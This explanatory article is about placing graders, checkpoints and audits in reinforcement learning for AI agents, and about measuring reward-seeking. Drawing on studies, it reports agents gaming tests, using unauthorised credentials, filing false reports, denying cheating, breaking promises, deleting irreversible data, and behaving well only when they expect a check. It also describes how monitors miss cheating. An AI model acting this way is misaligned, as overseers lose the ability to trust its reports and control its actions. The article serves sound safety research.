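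In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained their method, SOAP, without step labels, although they used some to tune its settings. SOAP reads an open model's internal activations as the model processes each step of a failed run. It learns patterns common to most steps and gives higher error scores to steps that fit them poorly.

The most suspicious step may only be a consequence of an earlier mistake. For example, one wrong click can lead to a series of visible errors and failed retries. SOAP therefore passes some of a step's suspicion back to the earlier steps it relied on, using the model's attention to estimate how much it drew on each.

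The table shows how often SOAP found the decisive step, compared with the best competing method using the same model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test set | SOAP | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | 47.6% | 39.7% |
| Who&When, made by hand | 34.5% | 21.8% |
| CORRECT-Error | 61.8% | 59.9% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 23.2% | 20.3% |

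With GPT-4o, a competing method scored 28.3% on the last set, higher than SOAP. Some of the test sets are small, and the hand-made one has only 58 runs. The results also aren't directly comparable with the judges' scores above, because the runs differ and SOAP is told in advance that each run failed.

At these accuracies, penalizing the single step a method names would often penalize the wrong one. The methods are more useful for choosing which part of a run a person should read. A developer can also collect the locations they identify across many failed runs and add checkpoints where those locations cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the median first mistake came at step 14 in software runs and step 7 in terminal runs, but the positions varied widely. Setup problems were most common early on, while declaring the task finished too soon mostly happened late.

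The annotators could not identify a single decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs. They did find one in 343 successful runs, so the first mistake doesn't always determine the result.

### If the agent learns where the checkpoints are

In Emadi's model, the agent's behaviour is fixed, so moving a checkpoint changes what the developer learns but not what the agent does. In training, an agent graded at every tenth step could learn to work carefully on those steps and cut corners in between, even if nobody told it the schedule. None of these studies trained agents under both fixed and random checkpoints, so the case for random placement is an inference.

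Emadi's random schedule did worse than even spacing, but it was only one random draw, and it left an 11-step gap. A developer could instead keep the checkpoints ten steps apart and start the sequence at a random step in each run. No gap would exceed ten steps, and the agent couldn't learn which steps were safe to neglect.

A random start should also provide better evidence about the hardest steps, by Emadi's measure. With η = 0.85 and a fixed schedule, a step ten steps before the next checkpoint keeps only about 20% of its evidence in every run. A random start varies that distance from one to ten steps, which raises the average to about 46%.

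A random start is enough if the grader reads the log after the run. But if checks interrupt the run, the agent can see when one has happened and predict the next. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), which is not about AI, describes a way to schedule inspections so that the chance of one doesn't depend on how many came before. For an agent, the equivalent is to give every step the same independent chance of a check. This allows longer gaps between checks. With a 10% chance at each step, there is about a 7% chance that the next 25 steps will all go unchecked.

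A grader that inspects only the current state at a checkpoint can miss an action that the agent has already reversed, such as the temporary approvals in *NFTBench*. Reading everything since the last checkpoint would reveal such actions, but it would take more work.

Irreversible actions need a different rule, because a later checkpoint can reveal the damage but can't undo it. In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory holding the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. Annotators had labeled 54% of the 65 as correct steps, so a grader that checks only whether a step advances the task could approve many of them.

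This favours checking every irreversible action before it happens, as well as the random checkpoints, although the study didn't test that policy. Searching commands for dangerous words would be a weak way to find such actions, since it would have missed 77% of the unsafe ones. For the payment agent, the developer could enforce the check through permissions, so that no command or script can delete customer records or issue a refund without approval.

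## Combining graders so that careful work pays best

A developer can combine graders so that each covers a gap the others leave, and can check on paper whether the combination is enough. The calculation below uses the five ways of handling the payment bug: careful work (A), a patch fitted to the visible tests (B), unauthorised credentials (C), the required calls without a working patch (D), and a good patch with a false claim in the report (E).

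### Listing the cheapest shortcut

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the ways an agent could earn the reward, with a rough effort cost for each.
2. Find the one that pays best under the current graders.
3. If it isn't careful work, add a grader that it fails and that careful work passes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until careful work pays best.

In the example, a run earns 10 if it passes every active check and nothing if it fails any of them. The costs of A to E are 6, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Subtracting them from the reward gives:

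| Active checks | A | B | C | D | E | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 4 | 8 | 6 | −3 | 5 | B |
| Hidden tests | 4 | −2 | 6 | −3 | 5 | C |
| Tool log | 4 | −2 | −4 | 7 | 5 | D |
| Hidden tests and log | 4 | −2 | −4 | −3 | 5 | E |
| Hidden tests, log and report | 4 | −2 | −4 | −3 | −5 | A |

With visible tests alone, B earns twice as much reward as careful work. Adding hidden tests catches B, but then C earns the most. Adding a check of the tool log catches C, which leaves E with the highest reward, and comparing the report with the log catches E. A developer who starts with the tool log encounters D first but ends up with the same three graders.

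B fails all three checks. C fails only the log check, D only the tests, and E only the report check, so removing any one of the three makes a shortcut the best choice again. A developer who tried the design only on B, the easiest shortcut, would wrongly conclude that any one of the checks was enough.

Developers can also change the ranking without adding a grader. If the agent uses the wrong credentials because the right ones keep expiring, the developer can issue longer-lasting ones, which makes careful work easier.

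GRPO doesn't subtract effort from a run's score, so the effort figures stand for whatever lowers a behaviour's average reward in training. Some developers do penalise effort directly. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the test result when a run exceeds a set number of steps. Without such a penalty, harder work usually earns less because it succeeds less often. If a pass earns 10, and careful work passes 70% of the time and a shortcut 90%, their average rewards are 7 and 9. That difference has the same effect as an effort saving of 2.

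The calculation covers only the listed shortcuts. It also treats each run as a whole, so it doesn't account for an agent planting a note early to influence a later grader, which is the problem MONA addresses.

### When the reward adds up the checks

The reward in the example is gated, meaning that the agent gets it only by passing every check. A developer could instead give each check a weight and add up the weights of the checks that pass. The table compares two sets of weights, listed in the order tests, log and report:

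| Behaviour | Fails | Weights 2, 6, 2 | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | All three | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | Log | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| D | Tests | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| E | Report | 3 | 3 | −5 |

With the first set, the highest-scoring agent makes all the right calls but never fixes the bug. The second set uses the same graders and total reward, but careful work scores highest.

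If the weights add up to W, careful work earns W − 6. A shortcut with cost c that fails a single check of weight w earns W − w − c. Careful work therefore pays more when

w > 6 − c

Each weight must exceed the effort that the agent saves by failing that check alone. That effort is 3 for the tests, 2 for the log and 1 for the report. The first set of weights breaks this rule because it gives the tests a weight of only 2.

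When a shortcut fails several checks, their combined weight must exceed the effort it saves. If the agent combines C and E, it uses 3 units of effort, saves 3, and loses 5 points under the second set of weights. Some shortcuts save more effort together than separately, so the developer also has to check those combinations.

Effort estimates are rough, so it helps to leave a margin. The three savings add up to 6, which leaves 4 of the 10 points. Dividing those 4 points equally among the three checks gives weights of about 4.33, 3.33 and 2.33, and careful work beats each single-check shortcut by about 1.33 points. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the smallest margin is 1 point.

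A gated reward gives a wider margin and requires less information. No shortcut on the list earns anything, so the best alternative to careful work is to do nothing, which yields 0. The developer only needs to know that the reward is worth more than the effort of earning it.

The rule for weights assumes that the developer adds the raw scores. *GDPO* instead normalises each score within the group before applying the weights. If a share p of runs pass a check, the normalised scores for passing and failing differ by 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)). This is 2 if half the runs pass and about 3 if seven of eight pass, so a check that few runs fail has more influence than its weight suggests.

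### Summed and gated rewards in training

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of reward to train a small coding agent based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The agent had 15 turns to fix a software issue. In each turn it could earn up to 0.4 for using the right format, making a call that ran and choosing a suitable tool. The outcome reward was 10 if the patch passed the tests, 0 if it failed them, −1 if the patch was empty and −2 if the agent never submitted one.

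When the reward was a sum, an agent that used all 15 turns and submitted nothing could earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. Submitting a failing patch after five turns earned at most 2. A correct patch would have earned far more, but the agent solved only 0.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before this training, so it had almost no chance to learn that. After 100 training steps, it submitted a patch in only 1.4% of runs, down from 47.6%. It often repeated a text-search command until it ran out of turns.

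The gated version rewarded individual turns only if the agent submitted a non-empty patch. The submission rate rose to 93.8% by step 75, then slipped to 80.6% by step 100. But at step 75 the agent had changed the code in only 22.4% of runs, so about three quarters of its submissions were empty. The penalty for an empty patch was 1 point smaller than for no patch, which gave the agent a reason to submit one even though it got no reward for its turns. Gating prevented the collapse, but the share of solved tasks stayed at 0.2%.

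Sun and colleagues also varied how strict the gate was. With no gate, both the submission rate and the share of runs that changed code fell to zero after 75 steps. Both rates improved more slowly when the gate opened only for solved tasks than when it opened for any submission.

Adjusting the weights works less reliably when one reward is much easier to earn than another. *GDPO* trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points.

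Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. With separately normalised rewards, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long. The model's accuracy before this training was 55.4%, so only gating combined with separate normalisation improved on it.

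### Checking only some runs

A developer may not be able to afford every check on every run, especially if a person has to compare the report with the log. Under a gated reward, the developer can audit a random share of runs and treat the check as passed in the others. If the audit rate is p, a shortcut that fails only that check earns 10(1 − p) − c on average. Careful work still earns 4, so it pays more when

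p > (6 − c) ÷ 10

The minimum rate for each check is the effort saved by skipping the work it covers, divided by the reward. If the other two checks always run, the minimum is just over 30% of runs for the tests, 20% for the log check, and 10% for the report check.

These limits are too low if the developer audits two checks at once. Suppose the tests always run, and the developer independently audits the log in 20% of runs and the report in 10%. An agent that combines C and E at a cost of 3 escapes both audits 72% of the time. It earns 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 3 = 4.2, slightly more than careful work. At audit rates of 25% and 15%, the combination earns about 3.4, and C or E alone earns 3.5.

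A solution that takes less auditing is to never audit the log and the report in the same run. With rates of 20% and 10%, the developer then catches the combined shortcut 30% of the time instead of 28%, which lowers the shortcut's average reward to exactly 4. Any rates slightly above 20% and 10% are therefore enough. Ten times each audit rate now acts like a weight, so the rule for weighted sums applies unchanged.

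Penalising a failed audit also allows lower audit rates. If a run that fails the tests loses 10 points instead of earning 0, D earns 7 − 20p on average, so the tests are needed on only 15% of runs. The drawback is that a mistaken audit takes more points from careful work. Doubling the reward would halve the required rate for a paid worker. But if effort counts against an agent because it lowers the chance of success, doubling the reward doesn't help, because it also doubles what the agent expects to lose through that effort.

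All these thresholds come from comparing average rewards, but GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so a rare success or failure can have a large effect on training. A developer should therefore set the rates well above the minimum.

A grader that catches D in 40% of runs gives D the same average reward as an audit that checks 40% of runs at random and never errs. But the grader may always miss the same kind of fault, whereas an audit misses faults at random. Training can then teach the agent to commit the kind the grader misses.

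### The cost of requiring everything

A gated reward is sparse, meaning few runs earn it. Suppose an agent passes the tests in 20% of runs, the log check in 30% and the report check in 50%, all independently. It then passes all three in only 3% of runs. The chance that all eight runs in a group fail is 0.97⁸, or about 78%, and the agent learns nothing from such a group. If the reward depended on the tests alone, that chance would be about 17%.

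These uninformative runs still take computation to generate. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* generates ten runs of each task, compares them, and discards any with an advantage of zero.

Even a single check can leave many problems without a signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that every answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, and on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better but had the same difficulty.

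Graders' mistakes also compound when work must pass every check. If each of three checks wrongly rejects careful work 10% of the time, careful work passes all three 73% of the time and earns 7.3 − 6 = 1.3 on average. With ten such checks, it would pass only 35% of the time and earn less than doing nothing. Under a weighted sum, the same error rate would lower careful work's average reward by 1 point, however many checks shared the 10 points.

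The developer could introduce the checks gradually, adding each one to the gate once the agent passes that check fairly often. But the agent may learn a shortcut before the check that would catch it becomes active.

### When the result and the process disagree

Several recent systems try to provide more feedback than a full gate without losing sight of the result. They differ mainly in how they treat a run whose result and process disagree:

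| Design | Good result, poor process | Poor result, good process |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that requires both | No reward | No reward |
| Process bonus for correct results | Reward for the result only | No reward |
| Process scores when every run fails | Full reward | Credit only if the whole group fails |
| Weighted sum | Reward for the result | Reward for the process |
| Result's credit redistributed among steps | Full credit, shared unevenly | Full blame, shared unevenly |

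**A bonus for correct results.** Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained a model to answer questions by searching and running code. A run with an invalid format scores −1, and one whose answer scores zero gets 0. Otherwise, the reward is

answer score + α × trajectory score

where α is a weight and a trained model supplies the trajectory score. The developer also caps the total. In the payment task, this design would give D nothing whatever the value of α. C would still earn the reward for a working patch, so the bonus would have to be worth more than the 2 units of effort that C saves.

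A wrong answer can open the gate because the answer score measures overlapping words. If the right answer is "New York City" and the agent says "New Jersey", one word matches and the score is 0.4, which is enough. A developer can fix this by requiring a higher score.

Removing the trajectory score reduced average accuracy on four tests from 34.95% to 28.97%. Most of the drop came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The full system solved seven of them, and the version without trajectory scores solved one. On the other three tests, the trajectory score raised accuracy by an average of about 1.3 points.

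The trajectory score may also reward the wrong habits. Gong and colleagues trained the scoring model on pairs of poor and repaired trajectories. When sorting trajectories with correct answers, they marked down any that contained words such as "maybe", "unsure" or "recheck". They also favoured shorter trajectories. The final model used an average of 251 tokens per question, about a quarter as many as the competing system Tool-Star. This is efficient, but a scoring model trained this way could teach a coding agent to hide its doubts and skip rechecking its work.

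**Process scores when every run fails.** *VeriGate* does not use process scores when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, it scores each step with a process reward model. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, normalised across all the steps in the group.

Averaging the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on six mathematics tests shows how much the gate matters:

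| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 24.8% |
| One process score per solution, always | 10.0% |
| One process score per solution, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| Credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
| Credit for each step, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Both kinds of process score did worse than checking the final answer alone when used without the gate, but better when used with it. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues added the answer reward to every step's process score, and raising its weight did not consistently improve results.

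The reported gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for the larger one are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains were 3.0 and 1.6. Much of the larger model's relative gain comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two.

VeriGate's gate opens on the hardest problems, where the process reward model's scores agree least with whether the answer is right. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling every step's credit by the same amount can't change training. Their proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps, which can raise the credit earlier steps get. If every step scores 0.9, the first step gets credit of 9 in a ten-step solution but 4.5 in a five-step one.

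VeriGate was designed to make up for missing rewards, and it does little about shortcuts that succeed. In a group where some payment patches pass the tests and others fail, C would get the same advantage as A.

Xu and colleagues combine the result and process scores in a weighted sum, with a weight of w on the result and 1 − w on the process. Both scores are between 0 and 1. The agent keeps its credit for verified steps even if its final answer is wrong. The first 50 updates use only the result. After that, the software draws a new w between 0 and 1 for each group of runs.

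In the payment task, again with 10 points to share, D would get the most points when w is below 0.3, and C would when w is above 0.8. This leaves aside the report and assumes that C loses the whole process reward. Averaged over all values of w, careful work would still get the most, with 4 points against 2 for D and 1 for C. So the random weights push some groups in the wrong direction, but the average direction is right.

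The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, show why the process can't replace the result:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.78% |
| Process only, checked against known evidence | 47.27% |
| Result only | 57.73% |
| Result and a language model's judgement of the process | 58.28% |
| Result and rule-based process checks | 60.18% |
| Result and process, checked against known evidence | 61.40% |

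The rule-based checks need no list of the correct evidence, yet they achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with one. On MATH-Vision, a test of visual mathematics, the language model judge did slightly better than the rules, which could confirm where an image crop came from but not whether the model had interpreted it correctly. Lee and colleagues' clinical reward was also a weighted sum.

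**Redistributing credit among steps.** *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan et al., 2026) introduces TASPO, a method in which the result determines a run's total credit and process information determines only how that credit is divided among the steps. A model extracts advice from the successful runs in a group, such as which action has to come first, and selects the advice that applies to each run. TASPO then measures how much more likely the advice makes each of the agent's actions.

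An action with more support than the run's other actions gets more credit in a successful run and less blame in a failed one. The weights on credit and blame stay positive and average 1. For example, three steps in a successful run might get weights of 1.4, 1 and 0.6.

Across three models and three sets of tasks, TASPO scored 10.6 points higher than GRPO on average, with gains ranging from about 1 to 27 points. Training directly on the advice worked much worse. On ALFWorld, the household text game, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 28.1% of the time, compared with 74.2% for GRPO and 86.3% for TASPO.

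The design works only if the result is trustworthy. If C passes the tests, every step in the run gets positive credit, including the call that used the wrong credentials. The design also provides no signal when every run fails. TASPO would suit the payment task only if the developer first built the log and report checks into the result it redistributes.

### Isolating what the agent learns from detected cheating

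Gating and weighting both have trouble when a monitor always misses the same kind of cheating, because penalising the cheating it catches makes the cheating it misses relatively more rewarding. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that leaves the reward unchanged and controls which parts of the model the training affects.

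The method, called GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new parameters. The "retain" set stays in the finished model, and the developer deletes the "forget" set after training. Both are active while the agent works on the target task. If the monitor flags a run, training updates only the forget set, with double the usual strength. Otherwise, training updates both sets. Cheating earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so the agent has no incentive to evade the monitor.

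The retain set must also learn to work alone, so GRAFT runs some of the training with only that set active. This part of the training uses a separate task, called an anchor, that ideally offers no way to cheat.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the environment from Khalifa and colleagues' study. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns a solution and a test, and gets full reward if its solution passes its own test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass.

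With a penalty for flagged runs, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but learned to remove the rule in about 26% of runs. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of runs during training, but after the forget set was removed, all kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero. In a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the share of puzzles the model solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

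Deleting parameters wasn't enough by itself. When Ward and colleagues trained both sets on every run and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

GRAFT also prevented the kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, probably because the model was already getting full reward with tests that always pass, so other tricks offered no advantage. This protection could fail if an undetected trick earned more reward or was easier to find.

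In six simpler environments, a 135-million-parameter model sometimes used undetected tricks during training, and GRAFT still reduced them in the finished model. In one environment, the model earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor detected every bonus word except "indeed". Under a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may absorb what different tricks have in common, but they call their evidence weak.

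They also applied GRAFT to imitation learning with Qwen3-32B, using recorded coding runs, half of which involved cheating. GRAFT received labels for only a fifth of the cheating runs. When explicitly instructed to cheat, the GRAFT-trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained only on honest runs. Without those instructions, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the test showed little difference between them. Each method had only one training run.

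GRAFT often learns the target task less well than a model trained with penalties. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and be removed with it. If the agent starts cheating in every run, it produces no honest work for training to reinforce. Removing the anchor reduced performance on the target task almost to zero in two of the six simple environments, but made no significant difference in Countdown-Code.

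The evidence differs most from practice in its monitors and tasks. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors instead of language models, and each task took a single turn. Ward and colleagues also chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

A developer with several monitors can use some in the reward and others to route updates. For the payment agent, the hidden tests and the credentials rule could stay in the gate because the agent has little influence over their verdicts. A language model that judges the report is easier to mislead, so the developer could use its verdict only to choose which parameters to update. The agent would then keep making false claims during training, and under GRAFT it may also keep cheating in other ways that the routing monitor flags. The developer would therefore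 have to run the training where none of this could do harm.

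## Testing whether a placement works

A design that looks sound can still fail because a grader doesn't read what the developer thinks it reads, or because the agent finds a shortcut the developer didn't list. The training score won't reveal either problem, since an agent that exploits a gap appears to improve. The developer can check the graders and logs before training starts, so it makes sense to do that first.

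### Changing one segment at a time

To find out whether a grader has access to the chain of thought, Redwood Research suggests taking random trajectories, changing only the reasoning, and seeing whether the score moves. The same test works for any other segment. For the payment task, a developer could start with a careful run, make four copies with one change each, and compare the graders' verdicts with the intended ones:

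| Change to the careful run | Hidden tests | Log check | Report check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning includes a plan to cheat | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The submitted patch no longer works | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One call uses the unauthorised credentials | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The report claims a check that never ran | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If a grader passes a copy it should fail, the placement has an unplanned gap. For example, the grader's input may leave out the tool calls, or cut the part of a long log that contains the bad call. If a grader fails the first copy, it is reading reasoning it shouldn't see.

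Each change has to be one that should affect the grader's score. A model that grades helpfulness might give the same score to reworded reasoning even if it reads every word, so adding a blatant plan to cheat is a better test.

A model's scores also vary when it grades the same run more than once. The developer can measure this variation by grading the original run several times, then look for score changes that exceed it. It is better to compare the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, than their average, because increases on some runs can cancel out decreases on others.

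The developer should repeat the test in every training environment. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's accidental grading of reasoning happened because many groups built environments in parallel and any of them could make the mistake. It also suggests paying special attention to influential parts of training, such as the end.

### Who wrote the log, and did the grader run?

A log check can't be more reliable than the log itself. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the records behind two public rankings of AI agents. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), includes the airline tasks from τ-bench.

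The τ-bench environment adds every action it runs to a list. To work out the correct final state, the grader then runs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the grader's actions to the same list. HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the stored lists with the tool calls in each model's raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

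If a developer trained an agent on how well such a list matched the reference solution, an agent that did nothing could get full marks. Removing the last few actions from each record wouldn't solve the problem, because the grader's actions are sometimes in the middle. Liu recommends labelling each action with who produced it and running the reference solution in a separate environment.

Replaying a log helps check its accuracy. When Liu replayed the stored actions from records whose reference solution had at least two steps, the result matched the recorded score in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the result matched in 92%.

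The developer should also confirm that the grader ran. τ-bench scores a conversation only when it formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often finished with a message that didn't formally end the conversation. The grader therefore scored only 51% of that agent's runs, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. The grader scored 98% of the runs by an agent built specifically for the benchmark.

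When Liu graded the missing runs on tasks that use the database, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap between the two agents. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 of the ungraded runs, the agent had made a required change correctly and still received zero.

In training, such zeros would discourage good work. The agent might also learn to transfer customers to a human needlessly, because transfers did trigger the grader. Reporting the share of runs that reached the grader would expose the problem.

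Updating a grader can change scores in a way that looks like a change in the agent. When Liu regraded four files of telecom runs with newer τ²-Bench software, the scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software misidentified the type of run and rebuilt the environment without the user's tools. A developer who updates a grader during training can regrade an old batch of runs to see how much of any change in scores comes from the update.

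### Watching a measure that earns no reward

Even a grader that works as designed may leave a gap, so the developer needs at least one measure that doesn't affect the reward. If the agent is getting better at the task, the training score and the unrewarded measure should both rise. If the training score keeps rising while the other measure stalls or falls, the agent may be exploiting a gap, as when success fell during training with Choudhury's learned step score.

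Models can pass far more tasks than they solve honestly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly. If a developer had used passes as a reward, more than a third of the rewarded passes would have involved cheating.

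*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect reward hacking in programming tasks: held-out tests, language model judges and a detector for edited test files. It checked the results against human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little to them.

A developer can also plant a shortcut whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for coding and other command-line tasks, so a program can count the exploits without help from a person or a model. In the payment task, the developer could leave a file of expected test results where the agent can reach it and record any attempt to open it. The count would be reliable for that shortcut but wouldn't include any others the agent found.

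Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The confessions described earlier came from models that OpenAI had trained to confess.

A measure that isn't used as a reward can still miss the same failures as the reward. For example, hidden tests kept out of training would still miss the use of unauthorised credentials and false reports. Having a person read a random sample of complete runs would cover more kinds of failure. If 1% of runs contain a shortcut that the reader would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

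### Why selection uses up a measure

A measure can lose its value even if no training run uses it as a reward. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models, of which 20 cheat. A monitor detects 10 of the cheating models and always misses the kind of cheating the other 10 use. If the developer knows that the monitor catches half of all cheating models, they can double the 10 detections to get the correct total of 20.

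The developer then discards the 10 detected models. The monitor finds no cheating among the remaining 90, so the developer's doubled estimate is also zero, but 10 of them cheat. The monitor is as accurate as before, but the developer has removed every model it could catch. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may similarly push models towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected.

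Picking the checkpoint with the best score also favours lucky measurements. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. A fresh measurement would correct for the luck but not for the blind spot.

The same thing can happen gradually as developers respond to problems. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI points out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new evaluations and then work to improve the scores. This may favour models that misbehave only where nobody is monitoring them.

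Developers can slow this process by keeping one measure in reserve and using it rarely, for example just before a release. If it reveals cheating, they should fix the cause. Trying different training recipes until the measure improves would make it less reliable at detecting cheating.

### Does the model follow the task or the grader?

A model might behave well on every measure because it expects each one to count toward its reward. This is reward-seeking, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what a grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, for example by skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can also behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

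To tell the two motives apart, a developer has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They avoided stating the beliefs in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might recognise that it was being tested.

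Researchers trained models on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

Most of the preferences concerned harmless coding habits. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. They then compared how often the copies used comprehensions:

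grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the rates were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Earlier attempts with only one party's preference failed because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

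They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. The reward depended only on unit tests, with no grading of the process, and the model had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the trained model's average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap for Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 to 15 points after similar training.

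The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so these models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as a particular trick. The study had no matching model trained with process grading, so it can't show whether a different placement would have prevented this.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues next examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. Of the four sets used to validate the method, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

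Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
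|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before learning either set of beliefs. The difference therefore came mainly from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model much more honest. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model valued keeping its word. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

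The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints differ from the model that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, but every checkpoint was trained on the same documents, so differences between them can't explain why the gap grew.

A result of zero would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training method many times to get reliable results, so a small gap on a new model could mean that the method had failed. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

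*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study, recommends testing checkpoints during training as well as after deployment. It also suggests that developers could treat a sudden rise in the grader gap as a warning that a grader is rewarding unintended behaviour, but the researchers haven't tested this use.

### Good behaviour in front of a grader

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In one test, o3 was told not to write code for intermediate calculations. A late checkpoint considered doing so anyway, reasoned that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. A grader that checks for code would record this as good behaviour, but the developer would learn little from it about what the model would do in a segment it believes nobody reads.

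More graded runs don't help much. Suppose a developer gives even odds that a model follows the rules for their own sake or only when it expects a check. Both kinds of model behave well when they expect a check, so after 1,000 good runs in which the model expected one, the odds are still even.

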